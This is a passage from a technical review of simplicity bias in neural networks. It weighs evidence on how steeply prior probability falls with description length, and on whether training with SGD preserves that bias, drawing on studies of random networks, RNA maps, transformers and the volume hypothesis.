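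| Range of μ | Fitted slope (powers of 10) | Slope a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| 3 to 4 | −0.17 | 0.56 |
| 3.57 to 4 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| Exactly 4 | +0.02 | −0.07 |

The strings' length and the scores' scale stay the same, so units cannot explain the slope's fall from 0.60 to about 0. The bias itself weakens as the sampling concentrates on chaotic behaviour, and at μ = 4 all strings are about equally likely.

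The value of 0.60 in the top row is harder to interpret. Dingle and colleagues judge that a line with a slope of 1 predicts these data remarkably well, although the fitted slope is much lower. Sampling probably accounts for some of the gap. With a million draws, any string that appears gets an estimated probability of at least one in a million, while the average probability of a 25-bit string is about 3 in 100 million. Rare strings that turn up therefore look more probable than they are, which raises the complex end of the line and flattens it. Too few samples can thus make a full-strength bias look weak, even on a calibrated scale.

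The height of the line gives another check. By the proof, the most complex 128-bit strings can have a probability of at most about 2^(−128), ignoring the constant. If the line rises from there by 0.8 of a doubling for each true bit by which complexity falls, it reaches only 2^(−25.6), or about one in 50 million, for the simplest strings. A full doubling per bit would bring it close to 1. *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* reports that a single function can have a prior probability as high as 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.8 slope. This evidence is only suggestive, because one exceptional function could be far more probable than all the others.

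The distribution of complexity among random outputs also reflects the strength of the bias. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible strings, so if a typical string's probability halves with each bit, every level of complexity has a similar total probability. With a weaker bias, most of the probability is at the complex levels. For μ between 0 and 4, strings from the logistic map had a mean complexity of 3.4 bits. At μ = 4, the mean was 16.4 bits, almost the same as the 16.2 bits for strings of coin flips.

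### Simple outputs that hardly ever occur

Even a perfectly calibrated slope does not determine the odds between two functions, because either of them may lie well below the line. If x lies D(x) bits below it and y lies D(y) bits below it, then

log₂(P(x)/P(y)) = a × ΔK̃ − D(x) + D(y)

where ΔK̃ is how much simpler x is than y. On Solomonoff's universal machine, the coding theorem keeps the D terms below a constant, but an ordinary map may have no efficient way of producing a given simple output. Alaskandarani and Dingle therefore consider the upper bound more fundamental than any lower one. If a simple map often produced complex outputs, it would be creating information, but nothing in information theory prevents a simple output from being rare.

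They found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map they examined. In one case, they coded each value in World Bank economic time series as 1 if it was above the series' average and 0 if it was below. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about 1,000 times as common as a row of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although both had the same low complexity score. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first pattern, whereas the second requires one very low value among many high ones.

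*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives a similar example from RNA. Two symmetric 15-letter structures have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer structure contains several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form. A factor of 560 is about 9 bits, so a difference this large could almost cancel a 10-bit advantage in description length.

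Some simple functions have a probability of exactly 0 for a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant c, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Suppose it has to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Then w₁ + c and w₂ + c must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, must be positive too. But the perceptron must output 0 when both inputs are off and when both are on, so c and w₁ + w₂ + c must each be zero or negative. Their sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no choice of weights and c works. A network with an additional layer can compute this function, but other architectures also have functions they can't compute.

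A poor complexity score is not the main cause of such cases. If the score misses a pattern, it makes a simple output look complex, which puts the output above the line rather than below it. But a score with too few distinct values can create some scatter by grouping outputs of different complexity together.

An output at least Δ bits below the line has at most 2^(−Δ) times the probability the bound allows it. By Kraft's inequality, the allowed probabilities of all outputs add up to no more than a constant, so the outputs at least Δ bits below the line have a total probability of at most about 2^(−Δ) times that constant. The 2020 paper gives the limit as 2^(−Δ+1), again up to a constant, which is about 0.2% for Δ = 10. Dingle and colleagues checked the limit on eight maps, including a perceptron and a two-layer neural network, and the totals fell roughly as predicted as Δ increased.

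In the supplement to a 2019 preprint of the same paper, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis also averaged the ratio of the bound to the true probability over random inputs. The average was typically between 10 and 100. An average of 10 means that at least 90% of random inputs give an output whose probability is within a factor of 100 (about 7 bits) of the bound. For an average of 100, the factor is 1,000 (about 10 bits).

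These guarantees apply to outputs produced by random draws. Outputs picked for another reason can fall much further below the bound, because most of a map's possible outputs may be rare. Alaskandarani and Dingle measured the difference by guessing that the simpler of two outputs is more probable. For a finite state transducer, a basic machine with a small fixed memory, the guess was right 79% of the time when random inputs generated the pair, but only 63% of the time when they chose the pair uniformly at random from all possible outputs. Blind guessing would score 50%. A schemer and a saint seem closer to a uniformly chosen pair, since theorists pick them for their goals and not because random parameters produced them.

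The bound can still be useful as an estimate. In *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) set a = 1 and b = 0 and predicted the probabilities of 17 RNA shapes from their complexity alone. The predictions correlated with the true probabilities at 0.74, and using them as a prior improved a classifier that had very little training data. They caution that individual predictions are sometimes quite poor.

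### What the inputs reveal

The 2020 paper also explains which simple outputs will be rare. One way to describe an input p is to name the output x that it produces and then give p's position on the list of all inputs that produce x. If there are N such inputs, the position takes log₂ N bits, so

K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + log₂ N + O(1)

For binary inputs of n bits, N equals P(x) × 2ⁿ. Substituting this and rearranging gives a lower bound on the probability:

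P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x|f,n) − [n − K(p|f,n)] + O(1))

The term in square brackets is the input's randomness deficit, the difference in bits between its full length and the length of its shortest description. The inequality holds for every input that produces x, so if even one of them is close to random, with a deficit near 0, x must lie near the line. An output can lie 10 bits below the line only if every input that produces it has a deficit of about 10 bits or more. In a neural network, only specially patterned parameter settings would compute such a function.

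The two RNA structures fit this account. The most complex sequence that folds into the common structure has an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, compared with 8.6 bits for the rare one. This difference of 12.8 bits is in the right direction but larger than the actual difference in rarity, which is about 9 bits.

Dingle and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network, a perceptron with seven inputs. They stored each of its seven weights and its constant in 3 bits, for a total of 24 bits, and tried all of the roughly 17 million possible settings. Functions further below the line again came from simpler settings, but accounting for the settings' complexity reduced the scatter less for the perceptron than for RNA or the transducer. The method also depends on finding the most complex setting that computes a given function. This usually requires checking every setting, which is infeasible for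 a network of any practical size.

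## How steep is the bias in randomly initialised networks?

Experiments on small networks with weights of ordinary size suggest a slope of about 1 per bit of description. The same bias has a slope of about 0.7 on the LZ scale that most of these experiments use. Very large weights can weaken the bias, and in an extreme case they remove it.

### Counting functions

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a seven-input network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and about 2,000 parameters. The network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. For their largest sample, they drew its parameters 10¹⁰ times.

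Functions came up repeatedly, which is already evidence of a strong bias. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat in 10¹⁰ draws would be less than one in a billion billion.

They then ranked the functions by frequency, with the most common at rank 1. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

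This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, the tenth most common 0.11% and the millionth about one in 89 million. It has no free parameters, because 88.7 is the value that makes the probabilities of all 2¹²⁸ functions add up to about 1. Drawing the networks' parameters from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

Zipf's law corresponds to a slope of 1, and showing this doesn't require a complexity score. Given the network, a function's rank r is enough to identify it, and stating the rank takes about log₂ r bits. Few functions can have a much shorter description, since fewer than r/1,000 descriptions are more than 10 bits shorter. A typical function at rank r therefore has a complexity of about log₂ r bits. Each extra bit doubles the rank, which halves the probability under Zipf's law. If probability fell as r^(−α) instead, the slope would be α.

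The complexity in this argument is conditional on the network. For tables of only 128 bits, a description of the network could be a substantial part of the total description length, so the argument is less informative about unconditional complexity.

The counts also cover only part of the range of probabilities. A function with a probability far below 10⁻¹⁰ is unlikely to appear in 10¹⁰ draws, so even the largest sample covers only about 33 bits of that range (10¹⁰ is about 2³³). Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, or about 130 bits, but this assumes that Zipf's law also holds for the functions they never sampled. If it does, roughly the 100 million most probable functions are each common enough to expect in the sample, and together they have only about a fifth of the total probability.

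The height of the curve gives the extrapolation some support, because it matches Zipf's law over all 2¹²⁸ functions. If the law held for only the first 2⁶⁰ functions and the rest never occurred, the constant would be 41.6 instead of 88.7, and every measured probability would be about twice as high. The match isn't conclusive, because the unseen part of the curve could have a different shape but the same total probability.

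### Making the weights larger

To see what a weaker bias would look like, Mingard and colleagues used a network whose bias they could adjust. It had 10 hidden layers of 40 tanh units, which squash any number into the range between −1 and 1, and the same inputs and output as in the earlier experiment. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation, or weight width, σ_w, between 1 and 8. For each width they took 10⁸ draws and scored the resulting functions by LZ complexity.

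They also added up the probabilities of all functions with the same score K to get a distribution over complexity, P(K). At σ_w = 1 this distribution was nearly flat, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. At σ_w = 8 almost all the probability was at the complex end.

As with the strings from the logistic map, a flat distribution implies a slope of 1 per true bit. This holds whatever units the score uses, because rescaling the score changes the number of units per bit but leaves a flat distribution flat.

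Mingard and colleagues say that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions, and one of them, the physicist Ard Louis, says "precisely" in an article for the University of Oxford. It would be safer to say that the bias nearly counteracts the growth. The difference is small over the whole range. Even if P(K) changed by a factor of 1,000 from one end to the other, the average slope would change by only about 0.08. The difference could matter more over short distances. If P(K) rose tenfold within a 10-bit stretch, the slope there would be about 0.67. The experiment is therefore better evidence about functions 100 bits apart than about functions 10 bits apart.

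It also concerns averages, while the simplicity-bias bound describes the most probable functions at each level of complexity. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues note that the average lies well below the maximum. Their example is a function of five inputs that outputs 1 exactly when the last two are equal. It is easy to describe and has a low LZ score, but it never appeared in 10⁸ draws at σ_w = 1.

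### How weak is the bias at a width of 8?

Even at σ_w = 8, the network favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The average probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so the simplest functions have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Such an event is too rare to count in 10⁸ draws, and at this width every function in the sample appeared only once. Mingard and colleagues approximated the probabilities of individual functions by dividing P(K) by the number of functions at each level, a method they call crude. For simple functions, they had to extrapolate both quantities beyond the data with straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

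Smaller networks provide a check on the straight-line extrapolation. With four inputs there are only 65,536 functions, so 10⁸ draws average about 1,500 per function. At σ_w = 1, Mingard and colleagues could therefore directly observe functions with probabilities far below the average. With five inputs there are about 4.3 billion functions. The sample at σ_w = 8 included the simplest ones, and P(K) clearly grew exponentially with complexity. This supports the extrapolation, although the LZ score is less reliable for such short tables.

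A factor of 10²⁵ is about 83 bits. The full range of P(f), which Mingard and colleagues put at about 38 orders of magnitude, is about 126 bits. If a full-strength bias would raise the simplest functions above the average by roughly the whole range, the slope at σ_w = 8 is about 83/126, or 0.66. This estimate is rough because it relies on the extrapolation and treats the slope as constant.

With a slope of 0.66, a random network at this width almost never computes a simple function, even though the bias of 10²⁵ makes each simple function much more probable than each complex one. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions but divides their average probability by only 1.58, so the total probability of a complexity level grows by a factor of about 1.27 per bit. It is roughly 10 times as high after 10 bits and more than 10 billion times as high after 100.

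### Slopes per unit and per bit

Neither Valle Pérez and colleagues nor Mingard and colleagues state a fitted value of a. The 2018 paper draws the bound as a line on a plot of probability against LZ complexity, without giving its slope. We can still estimate the slopes from the other numbers once we know how LZ units convert to bits.

Mingard and colleagues observed a maximum LZ score of 179 among 10⁸ random 128-bit strings. The lowest possible score is 7, for the strings of all 0s or all 1s. The range of 172 units thus covers about 127 true bits, or about 0.74 bits per unit on average. A full-strength bias should then have a slope of about 0.7 on the raw LZ scale.

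| Network | Evidence | Slope per LZ unit | Slope per true bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 hidden layers (Valle Pérez and colleagues) | Zipf's law | About 0.7 | About 1 |
| Tanh, 10 hidden layers, σ_w = 1 (Mingard and colleagues) | Nearly flat P(K) | About 0.7 | About 1 |
| Tanh, 10 hidden layers, σ_w = 8 (Mingard and colleagues) | Factor of 10²⁵ over the average | About 0.5 | About 0.66 |
| Tanh, unlimited depth, layer width and σ_w (Mingard and colleagues) | Proof | 0 | 0 |

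For the ordinary networks in this table, the right slope is about 1 when the difference in description length is measured in true bits. In the first two rows, the lower figure is due entirely to the units. Only the last two rows show a weaker bias, and they describe networks with unusually large weights, which Mingard and colleagues call "more artefactual". These results don't support the idea that the slope for neural networks is often well below 1.

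The number of bits that one LZ unit is worth also varies along the scale. Mingard and colleagues point out that LZ stretches differences in complexity most at the complex end, so a unit is worth less than 0.74 bits there and more at the simple end. The functions that appear often enough to be counted are mostly simple, so a line fitted to them could be steeper than 0.7 even if the bias per true bit is the same everywhere.

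Other complexity measures give broadly similar results. Besides LZ complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues tried the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function, and two measures of how readily its output changes when an input flips. Probability fell as complexity rose under all of them. Mingard and colleagues also found a clear difference between small and large weights when they replaced LZ complexity with formula length, or with entropy, which measures only how evenly a table divides into 0s and 1s.

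### Activation, depth and weight scale

According to Mingard and colleagues, Greg Yang and Hadi Salman showed in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) that simplicity bias starts to disappear in deep networks with tanh or similar units once the variance of the weights passes a threshold. Beyond this threshold the network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

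Mingard and colleagues prove that as the number of layers, the width of the layers and σ_w all go to infinity, the outputs for any two different inputs become uncorrelated. Each of the 128 entries in the function's table is then like an independent fair coin flip, so every function has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and the slope is 0. Mingard and colleagues do not say how quickly the bias should disappear on the way to this limit, so there is no theoretical prediction to compare with the estimate of 0.66 at σ_w = 8.

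Small weights have the opposite effect. In the ordered regime, where weights are small and the additive constants are large, all inputs become perfectly correlated as the signal passes through the layers, so a sufficiently deep network tends to give every input the same output. This suggests that a bias stronger than one halving per bit is possible in principle, but Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger. A referee asked them to try values of σ_w below 1, and the published paper reports broadly the same behaviour at those values.

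The scale of the weights has little effect on ReLU networks. One reason is that a ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged. In a ReLU network without additive constants, doubling every weight multiplies the output by a positive factor, so its sign and the network's yes-or-no answers stay the same. Dingle and colleagues similarly note that rescaling all of a perceptron's weights and its constant together doesn't change which functions are available. A tanh unit cannot scale in this way because its output never exceeds 1.

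Depth can strengthen or weaken the bias, depending on the activation function. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared ReLU networks with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 hidden layers, using a million draws for each. Going from zero to two hidden layers produced more complex functions, most likely because a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, cannot compute many of them. Adding more layers shifted the distribution back towards simple functions. In tanh networks with large weights, extra layers push the network further into the chaotic regime and weaken the bias.

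Mingard and colleagues also recount a proof for the perceptron from their 2019 work. In a perceptron with randomly drawn weights and no additive constant, the number of 1s in the table is equally likely to take any of its possible values. Only one table has no 1s, while about 2¹²⁴ tables have sixty-four, though a perceptron can compute only a small share of these. The table of all 0s is therefore as probable as all the tables with sixty-four 1s combined.

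This resembles the flat distribution over LZ complexity, except that the measure is the balance of 0s and 1s. Balance is coarser, because a table that alternates between 0 and 1 is perfectly balanced but simple. The same work proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks the bias towards unbalanced tables gets steadily stronger with depth. It also found a bias among equally balanced tables. For example, the alternating table was much more common than the average table with equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

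### Labelling images

One referee in the *Peer Review File* for the 2025 paper objected that nobody uses a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues answered that a larger network changes nothing fundamental, and that infinitely wide networks gave very similar results after learning from data. They compared their choice to the simplified models physicists use to study magnetism. Their answer is a fair defence of the network's size, but a wider network with seven inputs still has only 2¹²⁸ functions to choose from, so it doesn't test how the slope behaves on much larger problems.

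Image data come closer to realistic use. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 pictures from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and treated a function as a list of yes-or-no labels for them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists, too many to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats. Instead, they approximated the probabilities using the joint Gaussian distribution that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow. This method works even for a list that comes up only once.

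To test the method, they drew the parameters of an ordinary network 10 million times and recorded its labels for just 10 images of handwritten digits. The frequencies agreed very well with those from the Gaussian distribution. With 1,000 images they needed a further approximation, and two versions of it gave log probabilities that differed by up to about 10%. An error of that size could alter an estimated slope by a similar percentage.

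They then drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and compared the probability of each list of labels with its critical sample ratio. This is the share of images whose label would change under some small change to the image. Lists with a low ratio were much more probable, and Valle Pérez and colleagues call the correlation remarkably good.

The ratio is a fraction between 0 and 1, so a slope against it has no direct meaning in bits. Converting the slope to bits would require knowing how many lists of labels have each ratio. For the seven-input network, the count of functions at each LZ score made this conversion possible. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet compared complexity measures with one another on popular image datasets.

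Another experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues comes closer to measuring description length in bits. They calculated the probability that a random network gives the correct labels to 10,000 images. As they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, this probability fell by many orders of magnitude. Each random yes-or-no label adds at most one bit to the description, so the description length rose by a roughly known amount. But the calculation again used the Gaussian approximation, and it followed particular sets of labels without counting all the functions at each description length.

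Large weights have a similar effect on images. Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a 10-layer tanh network 20,000 times and recorded its labels for 1,000 handwritten digits. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 greatly increased the probability of complex labellings, again measured by the critical sample ratio. There is good evidence that a simplicity bias exists for images and depends on the size of the weights, but there is no slope for converting a difference in bits into a difference in probability.

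### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. In an early study of their simplicity bias, *Simplicity bias in transformers and their ability to learn sparse Boolean functions* (2022), Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues measured complexity by sensitivity, which is how often flipping a single input changes the output. Mingard and colleagues report that sensitivity correlated well with other complexity measures, both for transformers and an older type of language network. They also liken the findings to a result for random fully connected networks, which compute functions much less sensitive than functions chosen at random.

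*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with simpler networks after training. It uses parity tasks, in which the label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Those positions make up half of the input, and the network has to discover which half. Specifying the right half takes about 8 bits for a 10-bit input, which has 252 possible halves, and about 17.5 bits for a 20-bit input. Longer inputs therefore lengthen the description of the correct function by a known amount.

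Paren also gave some randomly chosen examples wrong labels. Transformers were better at ignoring these errors than plain multilayer networks, but they struggled to learn long parities even from a lot of data. The multilayer networks kept improving as the data grew. Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. He also cites Peters and colleagues (2026), who found this bias so extreme that they could construct noisy data sets from which transformers failed to learn.

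Parity is a hard test case because gradient-based training has difficulty with it even when the function has a short description. Paren found that some failures came from slow optimisation, since transformers given more training examples sometimes failed to fit even the training data within the allotted steps. The comparison is also complicated because his transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain networks, and only the transformers used dropout and weight decay, which discourage overfitting. The results are consistent with a stronger bias, but they don't show how many times a transformer's prior probability halves for each extra bit of description length.

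A transformer's bias also depends on details of its design, much as Teney had found for random networks. In *Can transformers really do it all?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed non-linear functions inside a transformer with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves for one task, using data that was not used to train the weights, then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch.

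On tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, the modified transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones, and on some tasks they generalised better. Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the modified designs did worse than a standard transformer. On ordinary text and code, the improvements were small but transferred better between data sets. Teney and colleagues conclude that different algorithmic tasks need quite different inductive biases. A single slope against LZ complexity would probably miss much of this variation, since two transformers could have the same slope and still favour different functions with the same LZ score.

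## Does the bias at initialisation survive training?

In small image classifiers with plenty of clean training data, training produces the most common functions about as often as random sampling does, usually to within a factor of ten. The frequencies differ much more when data are scarce or noisy. The experiments do not measure how steeply these frequencies change with description length.

### If training were random sampling

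The Guess and Check procedure repeatedly draws a network's parameters at random and keeps only the settings that fit all the training data. By Bayes' rule, this preserves the prior odds between functions that fit, so the slope stays the same.

Real training takes many small steps from a single starting point. Let P_B(f|S) be the probability that Guess and Check gives the function f with training data S, and let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that SGD ends at f. We can express the difference between them in bits:

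P_SGD(f|S) = P_B(f|S) × 2^t(f)

If t(f) is 3, training makes f eight times as likely as random sampling would. For two functions f and g that both fit the data and lie close to the simplicity-bias bound, with f simpler by ΔK bits,

log₂(odds) = a × ΔK + t(f) − t(g)

If t is unrelated to complexity, it scatters individual functions around the line but doesn't change the slope. A slope of 1 becomes 1.2 if t falls by an average of 0.2 for each extra bit of complexity, and 0.8 if t rises at that rate.

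One theoretical reason to expect t to be small is that SGD can approximate Bayesian sampling under some conditions. SGD estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, note that if this noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points, SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics, a random sampling method. With the right amount of noise, the probability of ending in a particular valley of the loss would match its Bayesian probability. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe how SGD with a constant learning rate approaches an optimum and then bounces around it, and how to tune SGD so that the bouncing approximates Bayesian sampling.

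Real training doesn't meet these conditions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that the noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply, and that Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to explore the whole space. They think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian distribution. They find it more realistic that training samples fairly between separate low-loss regions but not among the points within each region.

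### Counting where training ends

The most direct test is to train the same network many times and count the functions that result. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They defined a function by the labels the network gave to 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰, were compatible with the training data.

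They trained the network a million times from different random starting points, stopping as soon as it classified every training image correctly. For comparison, they drew a million samples from the Bayesian distribution, using the Gaussian approximation for very wide networks.

The two sets of frequencies typically agreed to within one order of magnitude. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Only 2.3% of training runs ended at functions absent from the million samples.

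One order of magnitude is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If two functions are each off by this much in opposite directions, the odds between them are off by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. At a slope of 1, a 10-bit advantage should give odds of about 1,000 to 1, but with this error the odds could be anywhere between 10 to 1 and 100,000 to 1. A 3-bit advantage could become odds of about 12 to 1 against the simpler function. These are bad cases, since the typical mismatch was smaller and some of it must come from counting rare functions only a few times.

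The experiment constrains the slope less tightly than the close agreement suggests. A million runs can only detect functions with probabilities above about one in a million, a range of 20 bits. If the mismatch changed by a factor of ten across this range, the slope would change by about 0.17. The main experiment shows no such drift, but it has no counts for functions less probable than that. Mingard and colleagues calculated that Bayesian probabilities can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and say they can only conjecture that SGD follows them over the whole range.

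They also tested convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network (an older design for text) on film reviews, and a small network on radar data. Besides SGD, they used Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, which adapt the step size separately for each parameter. The correlations were again good, though looser in many of the experiments with cross-entropy, the more popular measure of training error, so the evidence is least precise for the most common kind of training. Calculating Bayesian probabilities for cross-entropy requires an extra approximation, which may explain the looser fit.

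### Why large differences survive better than small ones

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement in terms of basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. The basin need not take up the same share of parameter space as the function itself, but if one function occupies a trillion times as much space as another, we would expect its basin to be much larger too. They compare this with RNA evolution, which tends to reach first the structures that random sequences produce most often. This explanation doesn't require training to run long enough to reach an equilibrium.

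The argument is weaker when functions occupy similar amounts of parameter space, because other influences on training can then outweigh the difference. To test this, Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, which made the Bayesian distribution much less concentrated. The average test error rose to 5.8% for the Bayesian samples and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples but only 24.3% of the training runs.

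Gradient descent also diverges from Bayesian sampling in the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, which the neural tangent kernel describes. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from this kernel and did not find some functions that were fairly common in the SGD runs, together making up about a third of them. Yet the kernel samples had an average error of 1.69%, almost the same as the Bayesian samples. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee similar probabilities for individual functions.

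### The volume hypothesis

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. If so, good generalisation might not depend on anything special about SGD. They reported that Guess and Check produced networks about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

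In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to a poor choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 7s using only 16 images. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. Standard starting weights raised SGD's average to 96.3% but did not improve Guess and Check, because rescaling the weights of each layer in a ReLU network leaves its predicted labels unchanged.

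Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted all 16 images, and test accuracy rose in almost every case. SGD must therefore be biased towards some well-fitting functions for reasons other than how much parameter space they occupy. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but not of Guess and Check, while adding depth affected both similarly. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser and the effect of depth from the architecture.

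Guess and Check only works on tiny data sets, because a random labelling fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Fitting 16 images takes about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 takes about 4 billion. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied larger data sets using methods from molecular physics in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They found that typical low-loss networks usually generalised at least as well as SGD-trained ones, though the advantage was smaller in wide networks.

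Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so that the number of possible networks is finite. To estimate how many of them have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Start from some network and propose flipping a few of its weights.
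2. Accept the change more readily if it leads to a combination of accuracies that currently seems rare.
3. Raise the estimated count for the combination where the walk now is, which discourages it from returning.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments, until the walk visits all combinations about equally often and the estimates settle.

Among networks that fit all the training data, the most common test accuracy is what random sampling would typically give. For the smallest of three networks, with about 76,000 weights, the results on ten kinds of handwritten digit were:

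| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The gap also shrank overall for the other networks and for pictures of clothing, though not at every step. For a deeper network, it rose from 6.5 to 7.1 points when the training set grew from 300 to 600 digits. Gradient descent on all the data at once kept a larger lead over random sampling in most cases, including 13.5 points for the network in the table at 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They caution that binary networks of this size differ from typical modern ones.

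A smaller gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a smaller t. As the training set grew, the networks that fitted it became more tightly concentrated around their most common accuracy, so a gap of 6.7 points at 600 images could be as improbable under random sampling as a much wider gap at 30. If the logarithm of the count falls off like a parabola, the improbability in bits is proportional to the curvature times the square of the gap. The square of the gap fell by a factor of about 17, so the curvature would have to rise by the same factor to keep the improbability unchanged. Pakman and colleagues found that the curvature rose, but give no figure that would show whether it rose that much.

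A mathematical result also counts against a universal volume hypothesis. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. It proves that Guess and Check generalises worse as the layers get wider, and worse than gradient descent when they are wide. Guess and Check generalises better as the number of layers increases.

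One way to study larger models is to estimate how much of the parameter space around a trained network produces nearly the same outputs. Scherlis and Belrose did this for an ordinary image network and for one deliberately trained to do badly on held-out pictures, and they found less of this space around the second network. This fits the volume hypothesis, but the method cannot detect differences of 10 bits. The basic version usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, and they do not know how close their improved version comes to the true volume.

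A function's prior probability is summed over every region of parameter space that computes it. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that many small regions can together outweigh a single large one. The simplicity-bias bound applies to the total over all regions, and the volume around one trained network is only part of that total.

Defenders of the sampling view can accept most of the evidence that the optimiser matters. Mingard and colleagues think the prior is the main reason large networks generalise at all, and they accept that the optimiser can make them generalise a little better. A t of 5 hardly matters between functions whose description lengths differ by 200 bits, but it can decide the outcome when they differ by 5 bits. The sampling view is therefore most secure for large differences in description length.

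### What could make the slope steeper or shallower?

*Starting weights and weight decay.* Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, asked how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its starting weights. They trained residual networks on CIFAR10 photographs, multiplying the starting weights by 25 different factors between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten runs for each. They then measured the spread in average test accuracy between the best and the worst scale. At a batch size of 128, they found:

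| Training method | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |

In the first row, test accuracy ranged from about 85% to 59%, although the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training data at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 made almost no difference. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, removed nearly all of the dependence on scale once its cumulative strength was large enough. Das and colleagues measure this strength as the decay rate times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The spread in accuracy was still 17.4 points at a strength of 0.94, but below 1 point at 4.7.

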